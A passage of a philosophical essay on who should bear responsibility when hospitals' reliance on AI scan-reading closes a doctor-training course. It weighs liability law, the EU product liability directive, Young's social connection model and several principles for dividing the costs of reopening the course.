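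Market-share liability might seem suited to this problem. The Supreme Court of California applied it in 1980 in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories, a case about DES, a drug doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, developed a tumour. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not show whose product her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the doses her mother took.

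Suppose three developers supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the region's AI readings, and nobody can say whose system led the hospitals to abandon the course. Under the same rule, they would pay €20 million, €12 million and €8 million towards restarting it. But the court in Sindell was dealing with uncertainty about which company had caused a particular injury, and each company had allegedly sold a dangerous drug. In the lock-in case, we may know exactly what everybody did and still doubt that selling a useful system to willing hospitals was wrong, and dividing the bill by market share does not resolve that doubt.

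When several parties cause a harm that cannot be divided, courts can instead make each of them liable for the whole, leaving whoever pays to recover money from the others. Sebok's *Damages* describes an American legal restatement under which two wrongdoers who simultaneously cause the same harm are both liable for all or part of the damages. This protects victims when some wrongdoers have no money. But making one hospital pay €40 million because it is the richest of the forty would be very harsh.

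A pooled fund avoids some of these problems. The United States uses a tax on every vaccine dose to compensate people for vaccine injuries, and Hilbert reports that about 60% of the awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A small charge on every AI reading could similarly pay for lost capacity. Nobody would have to prove who closed the course, but the fund would not hold anyone responsible for closing it.

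### What the EU's new product liability law covers

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, so AI systems that hospitals already use generally stay under the older rules. Its preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), counts AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, even when customers access the software only over the internet.

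Under the directive, only people, not organisations, have a right to compensation. They can claim only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the defective product itself, and for the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. According to the preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself.

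Lost fallback capacity is not on the list. If the developer triples its price, the hospitals have no claim, because they are organisations and their loss is financial. They also cannot claim for the closed course or their doctors' lost skills. A patient could not claim merely for living in a region where nobody can read scans without AI.

A patient could claim compensation if a defect in the AI led it to miss a tumour and the delay made the cancer worse. The developer could not reduce what it owed by pointing out that the hospital should have had a doctor able to catch the mistake, because the directive rules out reductions for what a third party did or failed to do. This gives developers a modest reason to want hospitals to keep skilled doctors, since developers do not have to pay for errors that doctors catch.

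Liability is less clear if the developer shuts the system down and a patient dies while waiting for a diagnosis. The developer is liable only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Under the preamble, a product that becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails could be defective, but withdrawing a service that worked well is harder to describe as a defect.

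The directive does help with proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove a defect or its connection to the injury, the patient need only show that the defect or connection is likely. The court must then presume it, though the developer can contest the presumption. A developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that it had not read the research would not be enough. But these rules all concern defects, and a society can become locked in to a system that has none. The right to compensation also normally expires after ten years, which may be too short when a profession loses its skills over a generation.

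The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so papers that describe the directive as adopted are mistaken. The directive would probably have done little about lock-in, because claimants would still have had to show a loss that national law recognises.

National legislatures can still provide compensation for other kinds of loss under separate laws. To cover lost fallback capacity, they would have to decide who could claim for it, since the hospitals that lost the capacity are also the ones that gave it up. They would also have to impose a duty beforehand. If the law required every hospital to keep two doctors who could read scans unaided, a hospital with none would be in breach whatever the other 39 had done, and a court could establish this without the NESS test. Thompson similarly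 recommends that, after a failure of government, particular people be appointed to watch for faults in an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. But it would be unfair to apply such a duty to decisions that hospitals made before it existed, so the duty would not help patients in a region where the course has already closed.

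## The social connection model: duties without blame

Somebody now has to reopen the training course, whoever was to blame for closing it. A court could at best hold a few parties liable for what they did. Young developed her social connection model for situations like this. Under the model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to help change those processes, whether or not they did anything wrong.

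Young meant the model to supplement liability, not replace it. She calls liability indispensable and thinks states should punish factory owners who break labour law. On this view, courts should still hold a developer liable for hiding its system's failures from hospitals. But an unjust arrangement can survive after courts have dealt with everyone who broke a rule, because people who followed the rules also helped sustain it.

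### What a shopper owes a seamstress

Young's main example is the clothing industry. She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines. An American importer passed the retailer's specifications to a Philippine exporter, the exporter hired a contractor, and the contractor used many small factories, which also gave out work to people sewing at home. Workers at the end of such chains often earn less than 6% of the shop price. The chain exists because people buy the clothes, so Young thinks a shopper has some responsibility for the conditions along it, even though the shopper hasn't hired or mistreated anyone.

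Young rejects two other explanations of that responsibility. If it came from shared citizenship, an American shopper would owe a Philippine worker nothing as a matter of justice. If it came from common humanity, the shopper would owe exactly the same to everybody on Earth. Young bases it on participation instead, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that we take on obligations to people by relying on them to do certain things when we act. Each hospital that stopped training doctors was counting on other hospitals to continue, so by O'Neill's argument it owed them something even before anyone came to harm.

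Young also differs from Hannah Arendt in basing responsibility on participation. Arendt thought that members of a political community share responsibility for what it does. According to Godoy's *Reconceiving Responsibility* (2013), Young called this a "mystification" because she thought people must be causally connected to an injustice to be responsible for it. So a foreign hospital with no links to the region would have no special responsibility for the closed course, only the ordinary duty to help people in need. A health minister who took office last week would soon have a special responsibility, because running the health service as usual helps to keep the course closed.

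In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin instead argues that people inside an unjust structure are responsible for it because their place in it gives them power to change it. The two accounts will usually apply to the same people. They could differ on a manager who withdrew from the course and then retired, who contributed a good deal to the problem but can now do very little about it.

### Five contrasts with liability

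Young contrasts her model with liability on five points, and each makes a difference to what the forty hospitals should do.

In her model, punishing the guilty does not relieve others of responsibility. If a factory hires thugs to beat its workers, the thugs and the managers who hired them are guilty of crimes, but clothing companies and shoppers remain responsible for poor conditions in the industry. Likewise, if a court fined the developer for paying hospitals to leave the course, all forty hospitals would still share the job of reopening it, including those that took no money.

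Young also judges the background conditions that people normally take for granted, not only departures from them. In the clothing industry, she questions the rush to produce new fashions each season and the practice of spending more on advertising than on decent working conditions. The hospitals' managers have similar habits, for which no board would discipline them. They judge a training budget by one hospital's accounts, and they choose an AI system on price and accuracy without asking who would do the work if it became unavailable.

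The model is mainly forward-looking because a structural injustice, unlike a robbery that has reached court, is usually still going on. Young observes that campaigners rarely try to shut down a bad factory, because two more are likely to open somewhere else. Similarly, punishing a hospital would not produce doctors who can read scans. The past is still useful for working out what to change, but it can mislead. Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the causes that started an injustice from those that maintain it. An introductory discount may have persuaded the hospitals to buy the AI, but if a shortage of teachers now keeps them dependent, banning discounts will not help much.

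People share this responsibility. Following the philosopher Larry May, Young distinguishes shared responsibility from an organisation's collective responsibility. A company can be responsible for something without any particular employee being responsible for it. When people share responsibility, each is personally responsible in part, but nobody can separate one person's part from the rest. This description fits a real health service better than it fits the forty hospitals.

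Godoy sees an advantage in this approach. Most theories of group responsibility have to explain how a group can form intentions and make decisions as a person does. Young avoids this problem by looking at the process that people take part in, so we don't have to assume that the forty hospitals decided anything together.

Finally, people can meet this responsibility only through collective action. One shopper who boycotts sweatshop clothes will not change conditions for the workers who make them, and one hospital that pays its €50,000 cannot save a course that needs 11 hospitals to pay. Young therefore wants people to persuade others, organise, and put pressure on institutions. Governments are often an effective means of doing this, but not the only one. A hospital that pays alone may avoid blame, but it would achieve more by getting ten others to sign an agreement, even if it held back its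 own money until they had all signed.

People acting together can also do more damage than one person could. Godoy gives the example of a ban on child labour in farms and textile factories, backed by the International Labour Organization in the 1990s. Many children lost their income overnight and had to turn to sex work or more dangerous workplaces. A campaign by well-staffed city hospitals against AI scan-reading could similarly leave a rural clinic with no readings. Godoy concludes that the people affected should help decide whether there is an injustice and what to do about it.

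### Is AI like cheap clothing?

Like cheap clothing, AI relies partly on poorly paid workers. Buddeberg draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label the data used to train AI systems. Many work very long hours on short contracts for pay at or below subsistence level. Buddeberg notes that few users of AI know how much of this work it requires, whereas buyers of cheap clothing tend to have some idea of how people make their clothes. Young's model applies to these workers almost unchanged. Applying it to lock-in takes more care, because that injustice lies in how people come to depend on AI, not in how companies produce it.

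The shopper and the seamstress are different people, usually in different countries. A doctor who relies on AI to read scans is in both positions, because she adds to the region's dependence and loses her own skill. Like the seamstress, she has her own reason to want things to change. Young's model can accommodate her, because Young thinks people who suffer from an injustice can share responsibility for changing it.

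Some people are exposed without using AI, such as a patient who has never touched a computer but whose hospital can't read scans without AI. Whether such people also contribute may depend on whether AI is part of society's basic structure, alongside institutions such as the legal system and the economy. Himmelreich and Lim discuss a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to treat it that way. If Gabriel is right, people take part in the arrangement by paying taxes, voting and using public services, even if they avoid every AI product. Himmelreich and Lim leave open whether AI needs a new theory of justice or existing theories can be applied to it.

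AI is also harder to avoid. Buddeberg points out that most people in rich countries could buy fewer cheap clothes without giving up anything they need, while AI is now almost unavoidable in many areas of life and can do a lot of good there. A patient can hardly refuse the only reading of her scan on offer. Under the liability model this would be a strong excuse, because she isn't acting freely. The excuse matters less for Young, who never thought people could escape responsibility by refusing to take part. Beck (2020) notes in *Two forms of responsibility* that Young's model covers even shoppers who try not to buy sweatshop goods. Buddeberg adds that people have a responsibility as citizens as well as users. The patient could accept the AI's reading and still ask at a public meeting who would read scans if the system failed.

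An example from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, which Browne discusses in Browne and McKeown's collection, suggests that it can be fair to give people a responsibility because of something they can't avoid doing. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on the lights in their house and sends a tiny current to a man strapped to a torture machine. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to him, but all of them together cause him severe pain. Nobody can light their home without adding to the current unless people organise to rewire the network.

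It would be harsh to blame anyone in this story for turning on the lights. But Sangiovanni thinks that people who know about the man and don't care are doing something objectionable. Browne replies that the example is too neat, because a wire leads from every switch to the victim, and nobody can trace a structural injustice that way. She is right that real cases are messier, but the example still shows that people can have a good excuse for using something unavoidable and no good excuse for refusing to help change it.

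The timing of the harm is a bigger problem for Young's model, because she was writing about workers who were already suffering. Suppose 15 of the 40 hospitals have left the course and 25 remain, so every patient can still see a doctor who reads scans unaided. Young's definition of structural injustice includes people who are under threat as well as those already harmed, but it is doubtful whether a possible shortage in ten years is enough of a threat. If it isn't, there is no injustice to remedy yet, and the hospitals become responsible only once the problem is expensive to fix.

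### Apel and the duty to notice

Buddeberg's answer draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who wrote about humanity's responsibility for the worldwide consequences of its collective actions. Apel argued that everyone who can take part in discussion is "co-responsible" for discovering shared problems, discussing them, and making sure someone is assigned to deal with them. This responsibility comes before any particular duty, since people can't neglect a task that nobody has thought of yet. Buddeberg combines Apel's idea with Young's more political account of how people should act together against injustice.

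Suppose nobody in the region counts the doctors who can still read scans unaided, because it has never been anyone's job. A court looking for a neglected duty would find none. On Apel's view, the people in a position to notice shared a responsibility to get the job assigned. This need not take much effort. A senior doctor who sees that new colleagues are helpless when the system is down could raise the problem at a staff meeting, and an institution could then take over the counting. Buddeberg cites the European AI Office, set up by the European Commission, as an example of an institution with this kind of role.

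People can also discuss what they want from AI before it has harmed anyone. Buddeberg asks whether doctors will still allow themselves to overrule an AI diagnosis, and how new doctors could learn to make independent judgements. Both questions already made sense while the training course was full. Apel wanted everyone affected by a decision to be able to demand reasons for it and judge them. Discussion on those terms might also have avoided the mistake behind the child labour ban.

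Young held people responsible only if they contributed to an injustice, whereas Apel held them responsible as members of a community that can discuss its problems. Apel's view is a little like the appeal to membership that Young rejected in Arendt, although his community has no national borders. It has an advantage for unchosen lock-in, because if people had to establish who was contributing to a harm before anyone had a duty to look for it, they would often start looking too late.

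When everyone shares a responsibility, each party can easily leave it to the others. Each hospital relied on the others to pay for training, and each might rely on them to warn the ministry. The temptation should be weaker with the warning, because a letter costs almost nothing and a place on the course costs €50,000 a year.

Buddeberg raises the more serious difficulty that AI companies increasingly control the platforms where public debate takes place, and so can influence the discussion that is supposed to keep them in check. Buddeberg isn't optimistic about the outcome but argues that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. This argument is convincing when the duty only requires speaking up, but much less so as a reason to keep paying for a course that is certain to close.

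### The clean slate

The emphasis on the future creates a problem when people do nothing. In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli make three objections.

They first argue that Young's view is inconsistent over time. On her view, people have strong reasons to act against an injustice today, but if they fail to act, however often, they have no stronger reasons to act tomorrow than they would otherwise have had.

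They also think this is unfair, because it rewards people for making themselves unable to help. Their example is a country that can't afford to improve working conditions because it has wasted its money on the military and on bad economic policies. If responsibility depends on what countries can do now, a more careful country has to bear more of the cost. One of the forty hospitals might have let its last expert doctors go and spent the savings on a grand entrance hall, while another kept two experts and some money in reserve. The region would then ask the careful hospital to provide both the teachers and the money.

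Their remaining objection is that a hospital manager who expected the ministry to ignore the past would have a good reason to leave the course early. The first hospital to leave saved about €50,000 a year, or about €500,000 if the course survived for ten more years, while the others kept paying. If the ministry then asks all forty hospitals for an equal share of the €40 million needed to restart the course, each pays €1 million, and the first to leave is still about €500,000 better off than those that stayed to the end.

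Barry and Ferracioli ask how Young would judge people who still haven't acted twenty years from now. If she would forgive them, the objections still apply, but if she would blame them, her model begins to look like the liability model.

Browne quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote in her foreword to Young's last book that if someone ought to take up a responsibility and doesn't, they have done something wrong once the time for acting has passed. Nussbaum thinks this follows from the meaning of "ought".

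Browne replies that this would make political life impossible. Rosa, a London tenant in Browne's example, could campaign for affordable housing. But she is also connected to thousands of other injustices, and if she is at fault for every one she doesn't fight, she is at fault nearly all the time. Browne therefore treats Young's responsibility as "imperfect", meaning that people have to do something but may choose what. Young also said that responsibilities leave more room for discretion than duties do.

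This protects Rosa, but not everybody. Someone who could choose among many good causes and does nothing for any of them has used that discretion poorly. A hospital manager responsible for training isn't in Rosa's position either, because this course is part of the job. Young seems to have accepted some of this. According to a review of her *Responsibility for Justice*, she let people decide how much they could do but thought others might criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless.

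### To blame for what?

A better reply to Nussbaum is to accept her point but specify what the person who failed is to blame for. Suppose the course closed in 2024 and one hospital had good excuses for leaving it. In 2027 the ministry invites all forty hospitals to join a new course, and this hospital refuses without giving a reason, though it can easily afford a place. It now deserves blame for refusing, but not for the 2024 closure, because its later refusal doesn't invalidate the excuses it had then.

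The hospital's refusal fits the liability model well. We know who refused and when, nobody forced the hospital to refuse, and the ministry had told it what was at stake. But if the hospital had done nothing wrong before 2027, we still need to explain why it had a duty to join. On Young's model, it has that duty because it takes part in the arrangement that keeps patients dependent. We can therefore use Young's model to explain the duty and the liability model to judge a failure to carry it out.

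Barry and Ferracioli could answer that their broader version of liability, which makes people bear some of the burdens of reform, also explains the duty. On this point they differ from Young mostly in vocabulary, but they still disagree with her about whether past failures should increase what someone owes.

It seems right for the ministry to ask more of the hospital that left first without a good excuse, and of the one that spent its training money on an entrance hall. This would largely answer all three of Barry and Ferracioli's objections. But somebody would have to keep records and judge excuses, which would revive the arguments about fault that Young hoped to avoid. That is worth doing when a failure is easy to establish, as with the refused invitation, but not to decide whether each medical student should have chosen a different specialty.

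Beck would abandon the contrast between two models. He proposes two forms of responsibility, interactional and structural, and holds that both can look backward as well as forward. We could then blame people for neglecting their structural responsibilities without treating them as if they had directly harmed someone. Beck also argues that Young misread Arendt, from whom she took the separation of guilt from political responsibility. Arendt thought complete powerlessness was a valid excuse for staying out of politics. Beck infers that people who have some power and refuse to use it can be blameworthy.

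Beck's terms are tidier than Young's and allow for the hospital that refused the ministry's invitation, but they don't settle when a failure is clear enough to deserve blame. Beck complains that Young was too vague about what each person has to do, even though she offered four considerations for deciding. It would be unfair to blame a patient for not doing enough about dependence on AI if nobody could tell her what would be enough, but a hospital that has received a dated letter asking for a specific contribution can't use that defence.

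### Blaming the powerful

Young had a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. If patients blamed the hospitals, the hospitals could point to the developer's discounts, the developer to its competitors, and the ministry to its budget. Each would have a point, but these arguments would not reopen the course.

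Barry and Ferracioli reply that blame can also motivate people to act. They think the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike. Shoppers who wore Nike shoes felt connected to the problem and wanted to act, rather than concluding that they had nothing to do with it. Both sides offer only examples, so it is hard to say how often blame helps. But Young may be right about blaming ordinary people, and Barry and Ferracioli may be right about blaming large companies.

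McKeown thinks people wrongly conflate responsibility with blame, and so conclude that injustices they didn't cause are none of their business (The Irish Times, 2024). Ordinary people usually neither intend a structural injustice nor cause it directly. But in Browne and McKeown, she argues that powerful agents who deliberately keep an injustice going, or who could relieve it and don't, bear moral responsibility as well as the blameless political responsibility that Young gave to everyone.

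Her argument depends on the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's account of power. A teacher has power over a student because parents, universities and employers take the teacher's grades seriously. If they stopped, the teacher would lose that power. The developer's power over the forty hospitals depends on other people in the same way. The ministry pays for AI readings, a regulator approves the system, and medical schools no longer teach the skill that would replace it. Any of them could weaken the developer's position by acting differently.

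McKeown adds that social structures give people incentives but don't determine what they do. Powerful agents have more resources and so more room to choose, which weakens their excuse that they acted under pressure. If the developer would still make a healthy profit without lobbying against a rule that doctors must practise unaided, it can't plausibly say that competition forced it to lobby.

The Wartenberg account also makes it hard to divide people into the powerful and the powerless. A teacher who can fail a student may be afraid of the student's parents. A hospital has little power over the developer but a lot over its own doctors, so it might deserve no blame for paying the developer's high price but considerable blame for penalising doctors who stop to check the AI. Himmelreich and Lim similarly say that most people can have a duty to reform an unjust structure without being to blame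 for it, though some may be blameworthy. It makes more sense to ask what a particular agent could have done about a particular problem than to decide in general whether it is powerful.

McKeown's claim about agents who deliberately maintain an injustice is easier to accept, since many of them are already blameworthy under the liability model. Her claim about agents who merely fail to relieve one needs a limit, because Browne's worry about Rosa applies to governments too. A ministry with €40 million might be able to restart the training course or repair a dangerous maternity ward, but not both. If it compares the two and chooses the ward, patients may disagree with the decision but have little reason to blame anyone for it. They would have far more reason if nobody at the ministry had read the warning about the course.

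## Principles for dividing the duties

The forty hospitals, the developer, the health ministry, the doctors and the patients could all agree that the training course should reopen, and still wait for one another to act. Somebody has to hire teachers and find €40 million. If the work were split equally, a patient would have to do as much as the ministry.

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, separates the question of who shares the duty in Young's model from the question of what each of them should do. In the model, everyone who takes part in the process behind the injustice shares the duty, and nobody else does. Gunnemyr rejects this restriction to participants because people with no connection to child prostitution, for example, seem to have a responsibility to reduce it sharply if they have the chance. Gunnemyr suggests that taking part seems decisive only because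 most participants also cause the injustice to continue, deserve blame for it, benefit from it, have ties to the victims, or can do something about it. Any of these might be a reason to give someone a larger share of the work.

To compare such reasons, suppose that the course has closed and that every hospital left for ordinary budget reasons. The developer did nothing to encourage this, but it has since raised its prices, which brings in an extra €6 million a year from the region. The ministry can order hospitals to train doctors and can pay for some of the training, but nobody warned it in time.

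### Contribution and benefit

The contribution principle puts the burden on those who helped cause the problem. Its best-known form is "polluter pays". Miller (2009), a political philosopher writing about climate change, supports it because it discourages pollution and treats people as agents who answer for their effects on the world. He would apply it even to a polluter who had no reason to think the waste was harmful. But he allows exceptions if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the wider community also gained a great deal. A developer whose AI system finds more tumours than the doctors did could claim both exceptions.

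Each party's contribution is also hard to determine. In one of Miller's examples, ten travellers hire a single camel, and it collapses when the ninth adds her bags. Miller thinks they all bear equal responsibility, because anyone could have predicted the collapse and the ninth had no other way to carry her things. He thinks early emitters of greenhouse gases were in a different position because they didn't know enough about the danger until about 1985, their emissions alone would have done limited harm, and their successors could have cut back.

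The hospitals fall between the two cases. The first 29 withdrawals left the course running, so they did no harm by themselves. If managers could expect other hospitals to face the same budget pressure, the thirtieth hospital to leave owes no more than the first, as with the camel. If the thirtieth knew its withdrawal would close the course, it owes more, because it could have stayed.

We also need to know who counts as a contributor. Moellendorf (2020), in *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology*, tests definitions against the financial crisis that began in 2007. Defining contributors as people who follow the rules of an unjust system leaves out borrowers who broke their contracts by defaulting, but including everyone who responds to the rules would count workers who strike against them. Moellendorf therefore tries a version that exempts people who are trying to change the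 rules. This could exempt a hospital that stops training doctors while lobbying for a publicly funded course. It seems better to exempt the lobbying but still count the decision to stop training doctors.

The strongest counterexample to the contribution principle is a problem that nobody caused. If an epidemic had killed all the region's teachers, somebody would still have a duty to train new ones, but the principle would provide no way to determine who.

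The benefit principle puts the burden on those who gained from an injustice, whether or not they caused it. Moellendorf traces the idea to the jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that anyone enriched by the spoils of an unjust war must give them back. Likewise, someone who innocently buys a stolen painting isn't entitled to keep it. With a structural injustice there may be no earlier fair arrangement to restore, so Moellendorf would instead have beneficiaries pay higher taxes and help change the rules.

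Under this principle, the developer owes something because it gains an extra €6 million a year. The hospitals would be excused, since each saves €50,000 a year on the course but now pays €150,000 more for AI, leaving it €100,000 worse off. It seems wrong that the organisations whose decisions closed the course should owe nothing because those decisions turned out badly for them too. Bystanders can also owe too much under this principle. A foreign hospital that hired the course's redundant teachers cheaply gained from the closure, but it would be odd to give it more of the job than the ministry.

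### Ability and cheapest avoidance

The ability principle puts the burden on those best able to deal with the problem. Its appeal is obvious when a child is drowning and one person on the beach is a much stronger swimmer than the others. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes a difficulty from David Miller's 2001 article *Distributing Responsibilities*. The strongest swimmer may also be fearful and find the rescue very distressing. Miller concludes that "ability" covers both how well someone can do a job and how hard it is on them, and that we have to weigh one against the other.

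Ballivian disagrees. Suppose two people are equally likely to save the child, but one is in a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that the water will ruin. Ballivian thinks both have the same capacity and an equally strong obligation to help. Cost may matter morally, but for some other reason. The disagreement is much smaller if somebody else can pay for the clothes.

The main counterexample to the ability principle is a careful hospital that has to bail out a wasteful one. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* describes this unfairness to the prudent.

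In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention is worthwhile. The cheapest cost avoider isn't always the party with the most money or power. A developer might be able to add a mode for unaided practice to its software for €100,000, which would be far cheaper than having every hospital build its own.

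But the person who can avoid the harm most cheaply may be its victim. Having junior doctors give up their Sunday mornings to practise without pay might cost the least, but it would still be unfair to make them do it. Calabresi himself treated justice as a limit on reducing costs. His principle is a good way to find the cheapest precaution, but it doesn't show that whoever takes the precaution should also pay for it.

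### Vulnerability and role

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to people who are particularly vulnerable to our actions. He thought this explained many duties that we usually attribute to promises or family ties. In his view, a parent has to feed a baby mainly because the baby depends on that parent. The more someone's interests depend on what a particular agent does, the more that agent owes them.

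Moellendorf points out that we can make someone less vulnerable either by weakening whatever threatens them or by helping them protect themselves. The developer could promise not to withdraw its service without two years' notice, or help train doctors to manage without the service.

Goodin's principle explains why the developer owes patients something even if it did nothing wrong, but it can penalise a party for staying. Suppose two developers served the region and one pulled out last year. Patients now depend completely on the one that remained, so it owes them a great deal, while the one that abandoned them no longer has anyone depending on it.

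Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, bases responsibility on social roles such as parent, teacher, employer or citizen. A social role is a set of expectations about what a person will and should do. These expectations come with the person's relationships to others, and people enforce them with rewards and penalties. Each person also has a "role-ideal", their own idea of how to perform the role well. A good teacher, for example, gives the scheduled lessons and also asks which courses are missing. People push the boundaries of their roles by asking such questions and acting on the answers, and Zheng thinks social structures change when enough people do this.

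Zheng considers this an improvement on Young's model in several ways. People can't escape responsibility by saying that they made no causal difference, because an unjust structure consists partly of people performing their roles. A role also gives people some idea of what to do. Nobody expects a teacher to process a hospital's neglected medical samples, but we can expect a head of radiology to ask who would read the scans if the AI failed. Asking this is part of doing her job well, which she already has to do, so it isn't an extra burden.

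The model's weak point is that people disagree about what doing a job well involves. The managers who stopped paying for the course may have thought that a good manager doesn't spend money on training that other hospitals already provide. Zheng accepts that the model doesn't determine which role-ideal is right, and replies that no theory of responsibility could. That reply is reasonable for a theory of why everyone has to think about injustice, but less satisfactory for deciding which manager should have paid.

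People also choose some roles more freely than others. In *Opting-In*, Fraser (2020) argues that Zheng's model can justify heavier demands only on people who chose their roles. That would let us ask more of a doctor, who chose a profession that has to train its successors, than of a patient. Marin appeals to people's positions in a structure instead of their roles, using the example of the "wages for housework" campaign. Marin's approach might suit patients better, because someone can be in a position to refuse or protest without having a job to perform well.

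### Young's four parameters and Miller's connections

Young offered four "parameters", rather than a single principle, to help people decide which injustices to work on, since nobody can work on all of them at once. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), a summary of one of her talks, lists them as power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

- Power is the capacity to change the process that produces the injustice. Those who have it should use it.
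- Privilege is the advantage that some people get from the process even if they have little power over it. Zheng's summary of Young's last book says that they should use their greater resources to change their habits and support other people's efforts.
- Interest is what someone stands to gain from change. Victims have the most to gain, so Young thinks they should publicise their situation and organise.
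- Collective ability is access to a group that can already act together, such as a union. Its members should try to get the group to act.

In the case of the forty hospitals, the ministry has the most power to change course. The developer has power and privilege, but it has an interest in keeping things as they are. Patients have the strongest interest in change, and the doctors' professional association can act collectively.

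Interest is the most contentious parameter. Moellendorf doubts that telling victims they are responsible helps. If self-interest hasn't moved them to act, a theory of responsibility is unlikely to. Criticising them for doing nothing comes close to blaming the victim, but if we can't criticise them, it is unclear what their responsibility amounts to. Young, however, wanted to avoid treating victims as helpless. One way to respect both concerns is to treat a strong interest as a reason to give patients a say in the new course, without making them set it up.

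Zheng adds that the parameters don't specify how much time or money anyone must give. Young meant them as guidance for people deciding what to do, so they were unlikely to yield a specific amount for each hospital.

David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* deals more directly with who should put things right. Miller calls this "remedial responsibility", a special obligation, not shared equally by everyone, to remedy a bad situation. In his "connection theory", an agent can have this obligation because it caused the situation, is morally to blame for it, is able to remedy it, or belongs to the same community as the people suffering. No connection always takes priority, so when several agents are connected to the victims, we have to judge in each case whose connection is strongest. Miller later added two more connections, which Dzah lists alongside the original four: benefit and what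 Miller calls outcome responsibility, which a person can have for the results of their actions without being to blame for them.

Miller's theory can handle cases where a single principle fails. After the epidemic nobody is to blame, so the ministry has to act because it is able to. But the theory depends heavily on judgement. Two people could apply it correctly and still disagree about whether the hospitals' causal connection outweighs the ministry's ability. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that agents who caused a harm, and are to blame for it, may avoid having to remedy it. Miller still has a good reason for wanting an answer in every case. He thinks it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we have to hold somebody responsible.

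### The principles applied

The table applies the six principles to the job of reopening the course and keeping it open. Each cell shows how strong the party's connection is and why.

| Principle | Developer | Hospitals | Ministry | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Some: it sold the system but closed nothing | Strong: their withdrawals closed the course | Some: it left training to forty separate budgets | Weak: few had a say in the budget | Very weak: they accepted the only care on offer |
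| Benefit | Strong: it earns €6 million more a year | None overall: each loses €100,000 a year | None clear: the closure brought it no money | Mixed: they work faster but lose a skill | Mixed: care may be cheaper to run but has no fallback |
| Ability | Some: it has money but few teachers | Some: they need at least 11 to join | Strong: it can order and fund training | Some: a few older doctors could teach | Weak: they can complain and vote |
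| Cheapest avoidance | Strong for software: one change reaches every hospital | Weak alone: one hospital can't save the course | Strong: one rule replaces forty negotiations | Some: a warning costs almost nothing | None: they have no cheap precaution |
| Vulnerability | Strong: everyone depends on its price and service | Strong: patients depend on their own hospital | Strong: only it can protect the whole region | Some: patients rely on their judgement | Very weak: hardly anyone depends on one patient's choice |
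| Role | Weak: its job is to supply a sound system | Some: they train staff, but nobody was in charge of the course | Strong: it looks after the health service as a whole | Some: their profession trains its successors | Weak: nobody chooses to be ill |

Patients have only light duties under every principle except benefit, and the ministry has a strong duty under most of them. The number of principles that agree doesn't settle the matter, because ability, cheapest avoidance and vulnerability all tend to pick out powerful parties and so are partly the same reason.

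The principles conflict most over the ministry, which is most able to reopen the course but did much less than the hospitals to close it. If contribution comes first, the hospitals should reopen the course, although they have already had difficulty acting together. If ability comes first, the ministry should reopen it, which may reward the hospitals for closing the old course by giving them a new one for free.

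### Acting and paying

Most of this conflict comes from treating "reopen the course" as one duty. It includes a duty to act, which means hiring teachers and making hospitals send doctors, and a duty to pay. The ministry can act and bill others for at least part of the cost. Similarly, if the person in work clothes is closer, she can save the child and somebody else can replace the clothes.

Separating the two duties largely answers Brooks, since the hospitals remain responsible even though the ministry is better at organising a course. It also fits Calabresi's principle, because the developer could build the practice mode for €100,000 while the hospitals shared the cost.

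The duty to act should go to someone who can carry it out. Money is easier to transfer, so a fair division of the costs can take account of what people did and what they gained. The costs of a state's duties eventually fall on individuals, and in *Distributing States' Duties* Collins makes the related proposal that these costs be divided according to the reasons the state has the duty, with other sources making up any shortfall.

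Suppose the developer has charged its higher price for three years and collected an extra €18 million, entirely because the hospitals have no alternative. If that dependence is an injustice, the developer has a weak claim to keep the money, even though it broke no rule. Taking it would leave €22 million of the €40 million still to be raised.

An equal split would cost each hospital €550,000, which could ruin a small one. Miller proposes "equal sacrifice" in his work on climate change. He argues that countries that can keep their people out of poverty should cut emissions to a level at which the cost per person, measured in lost economic growth, is the same in each. Hospitals could similarly each pay the same share of their budgets, which would be 0.5% if all forty together spend €4.4 billion a year. A rural hospital that spends €20 million would pay €100,000, and a city hospital that spends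 €200 million would pay €1 million.

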